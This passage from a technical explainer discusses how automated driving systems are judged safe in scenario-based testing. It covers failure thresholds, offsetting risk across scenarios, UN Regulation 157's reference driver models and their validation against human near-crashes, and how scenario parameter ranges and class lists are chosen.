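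A pass can be defined using many different margins. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) works through a lane change on a wet motorway at night. The system has to stay above a minimum time to collision, raised by 20% for the rain and darkness, limit its sideways acceleration, and settle near the middle of the new lane within three seconds. A run that misses any of these thresholds fails, so the failure region is the union of the regions for the separate thresholds. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics* (2023) applied published metrics to ordinary motorway driving and to recorded collisions and near misses, and found no dominant consensus among them. Two laboratories could therefore choose different defensible metrics and disagree about which runs failed.

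A badly combined score can reward a crash. Suppose a framework limits how often a system may come too close to another car, but counts each run only at its worst severity level. A system about to exceed that limit could stay within it by hitting the other car instead. Myers and Saigol avoid this by limiting events of a given severity or worse, so a collision also counts towards the limit for close approaches.

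An overly cautious system can also pass. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) gives the example of an autopilot that always yields at an empty intersection, which may pass safety tests while frustrating its users and disrupting traffic. In the invented class, a system could pass most tests by slowing almost to a stop whenever it detected a slower car in the next lane. This is one reason to have a separate criterion for keeping traffic moving.

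### Can good results offset a region of certain failure?

In a million cut-ins, the hypothetical system would crash 100 times and the reference driver 500 times. But the reference driver would have avoided all 100 of the system's crashes. Whether a regulator should approve the system depends on whether success in one part of a class can make up for failure in another.

The argument for approval is that rejecting the system means accepting 400 extra crashes per million cut-ins, provided the people it would replace drive about as well as the reference driver. This is the reasoning behind positive risk balance. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) explains that the term usually means a lower fatality rate than that of comparable human-driven cars. Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, list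 a similar but older principle, GAMAB, short for the French for "as a whole at least as good".

It may also be impractical to demand success in every preventable scenario. Myers and Saigol object that regulators would have to write and verify a driving algorithm, and that manufacturers might have to copy its decisions to be sure of never doing worse. Kusano and colleagues describe another difficulty with the reference model used by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. The model represents a sober driver who is always watching the danger. Waymo simulates it braking, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps the best outcome, whereas a human driver has to choose in advance. In reconstructions of fatal collisions, the model prevented 84% of the serious injury risk to the road users who had to react to someone else's mistake. A system could be much safer than ordinary drivers and still do worse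 than this model in some runs.

The best-developed case against offsetting comes from Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami. Their 2024 paper, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, treats safety as a set of constraints that a system must satisfy together, rather than a single quantity of risk to reduce. They imagine automation that halves total road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed, which improves the average but leaves pedestrians with a risk they did not choose.

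Koopman and Widen also discuss the recall of a driving automation system programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. They argue that even if a study found that rolling stops reduced rear-end collisions and improved safety overall, people would still see an unreasonable risk in a machine designed to break the law. The US road safety regulator has taken a similar approach. It looks for a defect or behaviour behind a pattern of losses, and according to Koopman and Widen, it has not historically weighed that defect against the vehicle's overall record. They still allow positive risk balance as one constraint, but satisfying it does not excuse a breach of another.

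Unlike a preventable pass, offsetting also depends on the exposure distribution, which may be wrong or may change. Weissensteiner and Stettinger expect that scenario parameters could shift as automated vehicles become more common. If the pocket's share of real cut-ins rose from 1 to 6 in 10,000 while the reference driver's crash rate stayed at 5, the invented system would no longer pass the benchmark, even with the same software.

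Waymo takes a middle course between judging a system by its average results and judging it by single events. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) calls the choice between the two a false one. Waymo groups its collision avoidance tests by the type of conflict and the kind of road user involved. Each test compares the system with a reference model and records whether it did better, worse or equally well, and each group has its own minimum score. Kusano and colleagues want this grouping to prevent a good overall result from hiding a poor result in one group. They don't weight the scenarios by how often they occur on the road, so a group's score reflects its mix of tests rather than a real crash rate.

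Larger groups allow more offsetting. Averaged over the whole invented class, the system beats the reference driver. But it fails if one group contains only cut-ins at 30 to 40 km/h and 25 to 35 m, because the pocket fills 16% of that group and the reference driver never crashes there. If the system had to match the driver in every possible group, one group would contain only the points where the system crashes and the driver does not. That group would have to have probability zero, which is effectively a preventable pass. The dispute is therefore partly about how finely to divide a class, and a company that drew the groups after seeing the results could hide almost any pocket.

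Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation, but Favarò and colleagues do not publish the targets in their account of its approval criteria, so readers cannot tell from it how large a region of failure the company would tolerate. Favarò and colleagues do report that single events have blocked entire deployments or led to restrictions on existing ones, so good averages have not always been enough.

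The case for offsetting is weaker once engineers have found the pocket. Before that, an estimate of P(F) may be the best available description of the remaining risk. Afterwards, they can repair the software or have the vehicle slow down beside much slower traffic, so approving the flaw and leaving the driving to people are no longer the only options. Myers and Saigol regard any broken prescriptive rule as a design flaw and fail the system for it, but they leave open whether regulators should accept systems with known flaws. If a repair delays the system's release by a year, however, the drivers it would have replaced continue to crash at their usual rate for that year.

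## Which collisions must be avoided: the reference driver in UN Regulation 157

If a system only has to avoid the collisions that a competent driver would have avoided, the rules have to define that driver. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, does so with values for reaction time and braking. The version that took effect in January 2023 generally bans the system from causing "reasonably foreseeable and preventable" collisions. It also requires the system to avoid a collision whenever it can do so safely and without causing another.

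### A requirement over a range, tested at points

Annex 5 of the regulation covers track tests. Its pass and fail criteria come only from the technical requirements in the main text, which are worded so that an examiner can derive a criterion for any combination of parameters under which the system is meant to work. For example, the system must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle at every speed up to its maximum, so a test at 47 km/h has a criterion even though the regulation doesn't mention that speed.

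The maker declares the limits within which the system works. The approval authority then chooses combinations of test conditions, such as speed, type of target and lane curvature, and records them so that others can repeat the tests. In cut-in tests, it must vary the time to collision, the distance, the relative speed and the sideways speed. The other vehicle must hold its speed in some tests and accelerate or brake in others, and some must use a motorcycle instead of a car if a suitable standard target exists. Because the regulation does not fix these values, it is harder for a maker to tune a system to them than to a published test.

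The authority must include "difficult" cases wherever a class contains them. These have an imminent collision risk, which means that braking at less than 5 m/s² would not prevent the crash. The authority must also include cases in which a collision is unavoidable, to check that the system does not "unreasonably switch" its control strategy, for instance by releasing the brakes once a crash is certain. If the authority agrees, the maker can show this with documents instead of a test.

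The requirement applies to a whole range, but the track tests check only points in it. Annex 4 covers the rest through an audit of the maker's analyses, test plans and simulations, with spot checks by the authority. Simulation can support the audit but cannot replace the track and road tests. The maker has to show that the system does not raise risk compared with manually driven vehicles, either overall or in any safety-relevant scenario, which limits how far good results in some scenarios can offset bad results in others.

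### The three classes in Annex 3

Annex 3 describes three classes of sudden disturbance, one of which is the cut-in. In a cut-out, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower or stationary one. In the deceleration class, the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly.

Like the cut-in, the other two classes use starting speeds and distances. A cut-out adds a third vehicle, with its own speed, width and distance. The deceleration class adds the hardest braking of the vehicle ahead and how quickly that braking builds up.

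Within each class, Annex 3 separates preventable from unpreventable scenarios by simulating "a competent and careful human driver". Either of its two simulations, performance model 1 or performance model 2, may serve as guidance. According to the annex, automated systems are expected to avoid some collisions that count as unpreventable by human standards.

Under model 1, every scenario in the deceleration class is preventable, because a driver who follows two seconds behind can avoid hitting a vehicle that brakes at up to 1 g, about 9.8 m/s². A system that never fails in a preventable scenario therefore never fails in this class. The regulation lets a system follow more closely than this driver, at 1.6 seconds when travelling at 60 km/h. But the system must still avoid a collision if the vehicle ahead brakes as hard as it can, unless that vehicle has just cut in and shortened the gap.

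### Model 1: a fixed delay, then hard braking

Performance model 1 represents a driver who does nothing for a fixed time and then brakes hard. In a cut-in, it works as follows:

1. The other car may wander up to 0.375 m from the middle of its lane without any response.
2. Once it goes beyond 0.375 m, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before braking starts.
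4. Braking builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or 7.59 m/s², and stays there.

There is one more condition. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is below 2 seconds.

These numbers give a simple boundary for the invented cut-in class, in which the ego vehicle drives at 60 km/h and the other car is 10 to 40 km/h slower. Suppose the other car keeps its speed and ends up in the ego vehicle's path, and leave the 2-second condition aside for now. Let v be the closing speed and d the gap when the other car goes beyond 0.375 m.

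During the 1.15 seconds before braking, the gap shrinks by 1.15v. Building up the braking evenly over 0.6 seconds costs about as much distance as waiting another 0.3 seconds and then braking fully at once. (The exact figure is 11 cm less.) Removing the closing speed at 7.59 m/s² then takes v²/(2 × 7.59). The driver avoids the collision if

d > 1.45v + v²/(2 × 7.59) − 0.11

with d in metres and v in metres per second.

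The table also shows how far the "difficult" band extends, calculated with the same delays but with braking limited to 5 m/s².

| Closing speed | Unpreventable below | Difficult up to |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 4.4 m | 4.7 m |
| 20 km/h | 10.0 m | 11.1 m |
| 30 km/h | 16.5 m | 19.0 m |
| 40 km/h | 24.1 m | 28.4 m |

When the closing speed quadruples, the boundary rises more than fivefold, from 4.4 m to 24.1 m, because braking distance depends on the square of speed. If all combinations of speed and gap in the class are equally likely, about 21% are unpreventable and just under 5% are difficult. An authority that drew twenty combinations at random would get about one difficult case on average and might well get none, so it makes sense that Annex 5 explicitly requires difficult cases.

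The 2-second condition does not change this boundary if the driver checks it at the end of the delay. With a closing speed of 40 km/h and a gap of 24.1 m, the time to collision has fallen to about one second by then. Annex 3 also allows slightly harder braking (0.85 g) once the other car is fully in front, which would shorten the longest gap in the table by less than a metre.

The sideways geometry matters more, because the invented class measures the gap from the first sideways movement. A car moving sideways at 1 m/s needs 0.375 seconds to leave the wandering zone, and at a closing speed of 40 km/h the gap shrinks by 4.2 m in that time. The required starting distance is therefore about 28.3 m. At very short distances the formula is too pessimistic, because the ego vehicle may pass the other car before that car reaches the ego vehicle's path.

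The hypothetical system always crashed at closing speeds of 33 to 37 km/h and distances of 28 to 32 m. Under model 1, all of these collisions must be avoided when the other car moves sideways at 1 m/s. In the hardest case, the gap is 24.1 m when the other car leaves the wandering zone, and the reference driver needs 21.7 m to avoid a collision.

### Where a formula replaces the driver

For a slower car that cuts in and keeps its speed, the regulation has a binding rule of its own. The driver models are guidance for conditions that the main text does not specify. The rule applies at the moment when the front wheel of the merging car is 0.3 m past the lane marking. If the sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds by then, the system must avoid the collision whenever

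TTC > v/(2 × 6) + 0.35

with the time in seconds. Multiplying by v turns this into a distance, v²/12 + 0.35v. It describes a vehicle that waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². The required gap is 14.2 m at a closing speed of 40 km/h and 4.5 m at 20 km/h.

These distances are much shorter than those for model 1, but the rule measures them later in the manoeuvre. If a car 1.8 m wide moves over at 1.5 m/s from the middle of a 3.5 m lane, its wheel has to travel 1.15 m to reach the measuring point, ignoring the width of the marking. That takes 0.77 seconds, long enough for the rule to apply. If the gap is 14.2 m at that point and the closing speed is 40 km/h, the gap was 19.9 m when the car left the wandering zone. Model 1 needs 24.1 m and would crash. In a fast cut-in, the binding rule can therefore require a system to avoid a collision that the regulation's own reference driver could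 not.

The rule also doesn't cover every case. If the same car started nearer the marking, its wheel might have to travel only 0.8 m to reach the measuring point. At 1.5 m/s, the movement would be visible for 0.53 seconds, which is too short for the rule to apply. The system would instead have to perform at least as well as a competent and careful driver, and the examiner could use the models for guidance.

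### Model 2: braking in proportion to the risk

Performance model 2, the Fuzzy Safety Model, comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). It represents a driver who slows down early to avoid dangerous situations. "Fuzzy" refers to fuzzy logic, in which a condition such as "this gap is unsafe" can be partly true, with a value between 0 and 1. The model makes two checks before it brakes.

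The sideways check finds a conflict if the other car is ahead, slower and moving towards the ego vehicle, and would reach the ego vehicle's path before the ego vehicle could get completely past it, with 0.1 seconds added as a margin. Suppose both cars are 4.5 m long, and the other car is 20 m ahead, 20 km/h slower and moving over at 1 m/s with 2 m to cover. It would reach the ego vehicle's path in 2 seconds, while the ego vehicle would need 5.2 seconds to pass, so there is a conflict. If the other car were 40 km/h slower and only 5 m ahead, the ego vehicle would be past in about 1.3 seconds and the model would not react.

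The lengthwise check calculates two numbers. The proactive metric, PFS, asks whether the ego vehicle could stop in time if the other car suddenly braked at 7 m/s². It is 0 when comfortable braking at 4 m/s² would be enough, 1 when even 6 m/s² would not be, and in between it changes in proportion to the gap. (The calculation for comfortable braking includes a small extra safety distance.) The critical metric, CFS, makes a similar comparison for a car that does not brake. The model then chooses its deceleration:

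- if CFS is 0, it brakes at 4 × PFS m/s²;
- if CFS is above 0, it brakes at 4 + 2 × CFS m/s².

It acts on this after a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, and the braking builds up at the same rate as in model 1.

In the example at 20 km/h and 20 m, PFS is 1 because the gap would be too short if the other car braked hard. CFS is 0 and stays there until the gap falls to about 8 m. Model 2 therefore starts braking at 4 m/s² after 0.75 seconds. Model 1 would wait 0.375 seconds for the other car to leave the wandering zone and another 1.15 seconds to react, then a moment longer because the time to collision is still slightly above 2 seconds. By the time model 1 brakes, model 2 has already halved the closing speed.

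### Tests against human drivers

Neither model is much use as a reference if competent people drive differently. The JRC examined this before the regulation adopted model 2. In *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, Mattas, Albano and colleagues (2022) compared four models: the two then in the regulation, the industry's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model, and their own Fuzzy Safety Model. The Fuzzy Safety Model anticipates danger, while the other three either do nothing or brake fully. Anticipation greatly reduced the number of unpreventable scenarios. When the team checked all four models against real traffic, the Fuzzy Safety Model was best at separating preventable scenarios from unpreventable ones, and on that basis it went into the proposal to amend the regulation.

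The comparison has two weaknesses. The people who judged the Fuzzy Safety Model most suitable had also designed it. The traffic data came from highD, a set of drone recordings of everyday driving on German motorways, which contains little evidence about what drivers do when a crash is close.

In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) tested human driver models on near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers driving their usual routes. They chose 38 events in which a slower car cut in abruptly and the driver behind braked. They reconstructed both vehicles' movements from video and radar, then simulated each event with a model responding in place of the driver. The car cutting in always followed its original path. When the simulated driver did not react at all, 24 of the 38 events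 ended in a crash.

| | Human drivers | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Typical start of braking (median) | – | 0.5 s later than the human | 0.7 s earlier than the human |
| Braked while the other car was still fully in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |

Model 1 did not brake in four of the events, none of which led to a crash, so its timing figures cover the other 34. It braked later than the human driver in 27 of those. Olleja and colleagues attribute this to the wandering threshold and the fixed delay. A driver who sees a car swerve across can react to its speed, but model 1 uses only the car's position and always has the same 1.15-second delay. In all three crashes, the other car was moving sideways relatively fast.

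Model 2, by contrast, started braking more than 2 seconds before the human in five events, and once it reacted to a car that was still two lanes away. According to Olleja and colleagues, the JRC's own comparison also found that it braked for cars in the next lane that never crossed the lane marking. They conclude that model 1 is neither competent nor careful, and that model 2 may be too careful.

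The comparison rests on only 38 events, and the human drivers avoided every crash partly because the researchers selected only near-crashes. But the larger set they started from contained just 3 crashes in 685 events. At that rate, 38 events would produce 0.17 crashes on average, well below the 3 that model 1 had. The evidence for late braking is stronger than the evidence for the crash rate, since late braking appears in most of the events. The effect of the choice of drivers is harder to assess. Two thirds were under 35, which suggests less experience than a "competent and careful" driver should have, but the exclusion of distracted drivers makes the sample more careful. Olleja and colleagues believe that the sample is closer to average drivers, or slightly worse ones. If so, a careful driver would have braked even earlier, and model 1 is further off than the table suggests.

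Real crashes are selected the opposite way, because every human driver in them failed to avoid the collision. Solin (2025), in *Assessing the crash avoidance potential of cut-in crashes*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, ran both models in crashes reconstructed from Volvo's accident database. In 13 of these, the other car began fully ahead and was hit by the front of the ego vehicle. Model 1 avoided 5 of the 13. Model 2 avoided 9 of 11, as Solin excluded two in which it had braked long before the cut-in began. With so few crashes, the 95% confidence intervals are wide and overlap, at 18% to 65% for model 1 and 52% to 95% for model 2. An idealised braking system that reacted faster than any real driver avoided all 13.

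The most recent work tests model 2 for a different purpose, ranking preventable scenarios by difficulty. Annex 5 already suggests this use, classing a cut-in as easy if PFS is at most 0.85, difficult if CFS is at least 0.9, and medium in between. Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) ran cut-ins on a test track and report that the tests were feasible and that the model sorted the preventable cases effectively. That would help an authority spread a few tests across the levels of difficulty. The result does not answer Olleja and colleagues' criticism, because a model can rank cut-ins correctly and still brake earlier than people do. Five of the eight researchers had also worked on the 2022 comparison, so the model has still not been independently tested for this use.

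### When the two models disagree

Whether a collision counts as preventable depends on which driver the examiner simulates, and the invented class shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the other car moves sideways at 1 m/s, and model 2 brakes at its full 6 m/s² after its reaction time. The table gives the approximate starting distance that each driver needs.

| Closing speed | Model 1 | Model 2 |
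|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 5.5 m | 3.3 m |
| 20 km/h | 12.1 m | 8.0 m |
| 30 km/h | 19.7 m | 14.0 m |
| 40 km/h | 28.3 m | 21.2 m |

Model 2 brakes less hard than model 1 but needs less distance to avoid a collision, because it reacts to the first sideways movement. Only model 2 avoids a collision at the combinations of speed and distance that fall between the two columns, which make up about 12% of the class. A system that crashed only in these cases would pass under model 1 and fail under model 2 on the same test results.

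If the reference driver reacts too late, the boundary is too lenient, and an approved system may crash where an ordinary driver would not. If the reference driver is overcautious, the boundary may be too strict. Olleja and colleagues describe a car that drifts slightly, settles, and a second or two later suddenly changes lanes. Model 2 avoids the crash because it has already slowed in response to the drift, but even a careful person might have ignored the drift and been hit. A manufacturer that copied this behaviour to be sure of passing would produce a car that brakes for harmless movements, which would annoy passengers and could endanger traffic behind.

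*A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) estimates the likelihood that a skilled and attentive driver could not avoid a collision, instead of classing the collision as either preventable or unpreventable. This accounts for differences in how drivers react, and a crash that nearly all of them would have avoided counts for more than one that half would have avoided. But the likelihood still comes from a simulated driver, and whether the chosen model is the right one remains a question for future work. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) found that the driver model also changes how much the choice of scenario parameters affects the result.

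Dropping the models would not remove the dependence. Each examiner would have to decide what a competent and careful driver could have done, and nobody outside could check that assumption. Because Annex 3 lists its delays and braking rates, Olleja and colleagues could test them and identify which ones were wrong. The two models also agree on most of the invented class. A cautious authority could hold the system to both and ask the maker to explain any crash in scenarios where the models disagree.

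However, agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it seems, because they share some limitations. Both can only brake, so a collision that a driver could have avoided by steering may count as unpreventable. Both also react only to cars ahead. In another 35 of the crashes Solin reconstructed, the other car started alongside or the first contact was not with the ego vehicle's front. Neither model avoided any of these. The idealised system avoided 26 when it braked at 1 g from the first sign of a lane change, and 15 with more realistic detection and braking. An examiner who relied on either model would excuse a system for all 35, although some would still count against it under the regulation's more general requirement to avoid any collision it safely can.

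## Choosing the classes and their ranges

A verdict on a system applies only to the classes that engineers have listed and the ranges they have set. In the invented cut-in class, the invented system did not pass everywhere because it had a pocket of failures at speed differences of 33 to 37 km/h. If the class had stopped at 30 km/h, the same software would have passed throughout.

### Where the ranges come from

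Recordings of ordinary traffic show what drivers usually do and how often, but they contain few dangerous moments. Crash records supply dangerous moments, but only from situations in which people failed. A situation that people handle easily but a camera system misinterprets, such as a life-size photograph of a pedestrian on the back of a bus, would not stand out in either source.

Physical limits determine the widest possible range. A car on a dry road can brake at about 1 g, and *UN Regulation No. 157* uses that value for the vehicle ahead. A range that extends to the physical limit covers everything possible, but it includes braking that hardly ever occurs. The declared ODD also limits the range, since a system that works only up to 60 km/h needs no tests at 100 km/h. Experts choose the rest from experience. Glasmacher and colleagues point out that expert lists and catalogues of crash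 types are hard to check for completeness because they don't formally record the assumptions and reasoning behind them.

Sensor range can also limit the ranges in a class. Elster, Linnhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Design Criteria for Logical Scenarios in Simulation-based Safety Validation*, calculated where a car's front radar could detect a pedestrian at a crosswalk. The maximum detection range depends on the radar's power and antenna, the pedestrian's reflectivity and the rain. In dry air it grows with the fourth root of reflectivity, so a target that reflects half as much is still detectable at 84% of the distance. They left out starting positions farther away than this range plus a safety margin. They also made the pedestrian start walking when the car reached a certain distance. Together these steps cut the number of position combinations from 7,413,705 to 24,531.

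The saving risks leaving out important tests. Elster and colleagues exclude objects that the sensors cannot detect, reasoning that a test based on one will fail. This is harmless if the object is 200 m away and the radar will detect it later. But a car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 6 m/s² after half a second needs about 23 m to stop. If the radar could not detect a pedestrian within that distance, the excluded tests would be the most important ones.

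The suitable range for a parameter may also depend on the class. *When and How Severely* (2026) examines driving software based on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and text into driving actions. It finds that a single limit on sensor noise is too strict for four of six scenarios, so it sets a separate limit for each.

### Computing what is reasonably foreseeable

The regulation's reference drivers decide only which collisions are preventable. To decide which are "reasonably foreseeable", Erwin de Gelder and Olaf Op den Camp of TNO, a Dutch research organisation, proposed a calculation in *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable*. They count a scenario as foreseeable if its parameters lie inside a range that real traffic rarely leaves. If a vehicle meets the class e times per hour, the range has to satisfy

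e × P(outside the range) = θ

where θ is the tolerated number of encounters per hour outside the range.

The data came from 20 experienced drivers, who each drove the same 50 km route six times in a car with three radars and a camera. In 63 hours they met 297 cut-ins, or 4.71 per hour. If θ, the rate of cut-ins that the range may leave out, is 0.1 per hour, the range may leave out 0.1/4.71, or 2.1%, of cut-ins.

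De Gelder and Op den Camp used two methods to estimate the exposure distribution. Kernel density estimation places a small bell curve on each recorded cut-in and adds the curves, which gives a joint distribution of the gap, the ego vehicle's speed and the ratio of the two speeds. The extreme-value method uses only the speed ratio. It fits a curve designed for the tails of distributions to the 10% of cut-ins with the lowest ratios. The table converts their limits on the ratio into speed differences for an ego vehicle at 60 km/h.

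| Method | θ = 0.1 per hour | θ = 0.01 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | Up to 18 km/h slower | Up to 54 km/h slower |
| Extreme values | Up to 11 km/h slower | Up to 35 km/h slower |

With the looser threshold, both methods classify the invented system's failures at 33 to 37 km/h as unforeseeable. With the stricter one, kernel density estimation includes that whole interval, while the extreme-value limit falls in the middle of it. The equation also has many solutions, because an engineer can widen the range of gaps and narrow the range of speeds without changing the total probability outside those ranges.

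The figures in the right-hand column are also uncertain. As a rule of thumb, de Gelder and Op den Camp want about 1/θ hours of data, or 100 hours here. With only 63 hours, the kernel limits lie beyond the most extreme recorded cut-ins and depend on the shape of the bell curve, which the researchers chose to make the calculation feasible.

Even the stricter threshold is loose for a large fleet. A thousand cars that each drive for an hour a day would meet ten cut-ins outside the range every day. To reduce that to one a year, θ would have to fall to one in 365,000 hours, and the recordings would have to be about that long. De Gelder and Op den Camp used their two thresholds only as illustrations and left finding the right value to future work.

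How often an event happens is also a debatable test of whether it is foreseeable. A driver who has never seen a child run out after a ball may still anticipate it. According to the same paper, Waymo's engineers construct scenarios that may never have occurred in their driving data and treat them as reasonably foreseeable.

### Parameters that depend on one another

Drawing parameters independently adds impossible combinations to a class and distorts how often the real ones appear. Suppose half of all cut-ins on some road come from drivers who are 10 to 20 km/h slower than the vehicle behind and pull in 15 to 18 m ahead of it. The other half come from a slip road, where drivers are 30 to 40 km/h slower but leave 35 to 45 m. If the cars cutting in move sideways at 1 m/s, the regulation's performance model 1 avoids a collision in all of these cases.

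An engineer who draws speed and distance independently from these records will get four combinations, each a quarter of the time. Two of them never occur on this road, so the two real ones appear half as often as they should. In one of the false combinations, a car 30 to 40 km/h slower cuts in only 15 to 18 m ahead, and model 1 always crashes. The engineer would conclude that a quarter of the cut-ins on this road are unpreventable, when none are.

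Some methods nevertheless assume that parameters are independent. Nakamura and colleagues, whose method de Gelder and Op den Camp compare with their own, fit a separate curve to each parameter. De Gelder and Op den Camp could not justify assuming independence for their data, although they concede that doing so would probably give more accurate results where the assumption holds. Their kernel method accounts for the dependence between parameters when it estimates probabilities. But the range it produces is still a box, so tests spread evenly over it will again include unrealistic combinations.

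Conditions that disturb the system can also depend on the scenario. Fog may confuse a camera and also change the gaps other drivers leave. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) notes that ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, requires engineers to take such dependence into account. If fog and short gaps tend to occur together, an engineer who multiplies their separate frequencies could greatly underestimate how often they coincide.

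### Parameters left out

If a class leaves out a parameter such as road friction, the simulator still needs a value for it, so every run uses the same one, usually that of a dry road. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) counts weather, lighting and road conditions among the factors that belong in scenarios under ISO 21448.

Friction strongly affects the invented class. At a closing speed of 40 km/h, performance model 1 needs a gap of 24.1 m on a dry road. If the surface allows only 3 m/s² of braking, as packed snow might, it needs about 37 m. Any gap between these two figures is therefore safe in dry-road tests but leads to a crash on the snow.

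The omission distorts estimates of risk too. Suppose a system crashes in 1 of 10,000 cut-ins on dry roads and in 50 of 10,000 on slippery ones, and 5% of its cut-ins happen on slippery roads. Its overall rate is

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.45 per 10,000

With a limit of 2 per 10,000, it passes if the class contains only dry roads and fails if friction is a parameter.

The sun's height and direction affect a camera but not the brakes. If a class specifies only "daylight", the simulated sun may stay high in every run, and even a thousand passes would not show that the system can drive west into a low evening sun.

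Leaving a vehicle out of a class can matter as much as leaving out a condition. Suppose the ego vehicle slows by 40 km/h in response to a cut-in, and the driver behind brakes equally hard but 1.15 seconds later. The gap between them shrinks by 12.8 m, so a car following 12 m behind would hit the ego vehicle. In a class with only the ego vehicle and the one cutting in, the same braking would pass. A car alongside could also block a swerve that looked safe in a test without it.

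Engineers cannot include every conceivable parameter, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. They therefore have to find out which omissions change the results.

### How Regulation 157 simplifies its scenarios

In *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, De Gelder and Op den Camp examined whether simplifying real manoeuvres changes the verdict in the regulation's three classes. The regulation's parameters for a cut-in describe a car that keeps a constant forward speed and moves sideways at a steady rate, but real drivers speed up, brake and change lanes along a curve. The researchers simulated each recorded manoeuvre as it happened and again in simplified form, then compared the verdicts.

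The researchers selected 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs and 482 cases of the vehicle ahead braking from highD, the drone footage of German motorways. None of these contained a near-collision, so the researchers ran each one at ten starting distances, from 2 seconds behind the other vehicle down to 0.2 seconds. Four driver models took the place of the system under test: the regulation's two performance models, a model based on its binding cut-in rule, and the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety model. Depending on the criterion, a run failed if there was a collision, if time to collision dropped to 1 second, or if avoiding a collision required more than a set level of braking.

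To compare the verdicts, they used the F1 score, which combines two shares. Recall is the share of failures in the recorded versions that also appear in the simplified ones. Precision is the share of failures in the simplified versions that are real. If 100 recorded runs fail, and 80 simplified runs fail of which 60 match, recall is 0.6 and precision is 0.75:

F1 = 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67

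A score of 1 means that the simplification changed no verdicts.

For cut-ins, adding the other car's average acceleration as a parameter improved the scores. Removing its sideways speed, so that it changed lanes instantly, generally made the scores much worse. The driver models had less time to react and failed in situations they had handled in the recorded version.

The main alternative was singular value decomposition, which finds a few typical shapes in the recorded movements and describes each manoeuvre as a weighted mixture of them. With four or five parameters, it generally gave the best results for cut-ins.

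When the vehicle ahead braked, the regulation's parameters did badly with most combinations of driver model and criterion. Many failures disappeared in the simplified version, probably because an average deceleration smooths out brief hard braking. Five parameters from the decomposition gave the best results under all but two criteria. Under those two, the binding rule's driver failed 4,819 of 4,820 recorded runs, so every simplification could easily match the outcomes and scored perfectly.

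No description was clearly best for cut-outs. Three and five parameters from the decomposition gave low scores. The two drivers that react late, the binding rule and model 1, were so sensitive to small changes in speed that only the descriptions with average acceleration worked well for them. The best description of a scenario therefore depends on the system under test, which makes it hard for a regulation to specify one in advance.

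A failure that appears only in the simplified version creates extra work for a safe system, whereas one that disappears in simplification may let a dangerous system through. De Gelder and Op den Camp suggest that recall alone might be enough for safety. They accept that a simpler description may sometimes be preferable despite a lower score, because more parameters make the exposure distribution harder to estimate and the space harder to cover with tests. They recommend that the regulation require a justification of the chosen parameters. They also suggest continuing to replay some recorded scenarios unsimplified, to check that the parameters are still appropriate.

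### Is the list of classes complete?

If no class includes a tyre rolling across the road, the tests will miss it, however well the ranges for cut-ins are chosen. Glasmacher and colleagues therefore separate completeness from coverage. A list of classes is either complete enough for its purpose or not, depending on whether it captures all relevant driving situations. Coverage is a matter of degree and includes how much of each class the tests or data have reached.

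To argue that the list is complete, they break that claim into smaller ones based on a six-layer model of traffic: roads, roadside structures, temporary changes to either, moving objects, environmental conditions and digital information. They then look for evidence against each smaller claim. For example, if the list of interactions between road users were incomplete, some moments in real traffic would fit none of the listed types.

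Glasmacher and colleagues tested their list of basic interaction types on inD, a set of drone recordings with 13,499 trajectories from four urban intersections in Germany. Software found 59,253 instances of these types, with at least one in every second of the recordings. That supports the list for these intersections, at this level of detail. But the test ignored perception and assumed a system that responds only to how things move, so it could not have revealed gaps involving glare or a dirty lens. Glasmacher and colleagues say that four intersections are far from complete for any reasonable ODD. They add that a sufficient list can become outdated, for instance when new kinds of road user appear.

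In a similar check on highD, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp did find a gap (*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, 2024). Ten types of motorway scenario accounted for only about 75% of the recorded moments. Adding one more type, in which the ego vehicle has no vehicle ahead of it, could raise this to 100%.

That 100% is less reassuring than it looks, because the new type is defined by what is absent. It covers an empty road, but also any moment when vehicles beside or behind the ego vehicle are doing something nobody has listed. Glasmacher and colleagues warn against such definitions and require each type to describe what is present, so that anything unknown is not counted under a known type. Even with careful definitions, neither check can find a situation that is missing from the recordings.

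Another approach generates combinations of features first and then looks for them in the data. In *Tree-Based Scenario Classification*, Schallau, Naujokat and colleagues (2023) arranged features of urban driving in a tree, with branches for road type, traffic, manoeuvres, weather and time of day. The tree rules out some impossible combinations, such as a lane change on a single-lane road. Each remaining combination is a type of situation without numerical ranges. They simulated 100 five-minute runs in CARLA with up to 200 vehicles and treated each vehicle in turn as the ego vehicle, which gave 1,104 hours of driving in 113,767 segments.

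| Features considered | Combinations observed |
|---|---|
| Roads and signs | 100% |
| Moving objects | 72% |
| Both of these | 48% |
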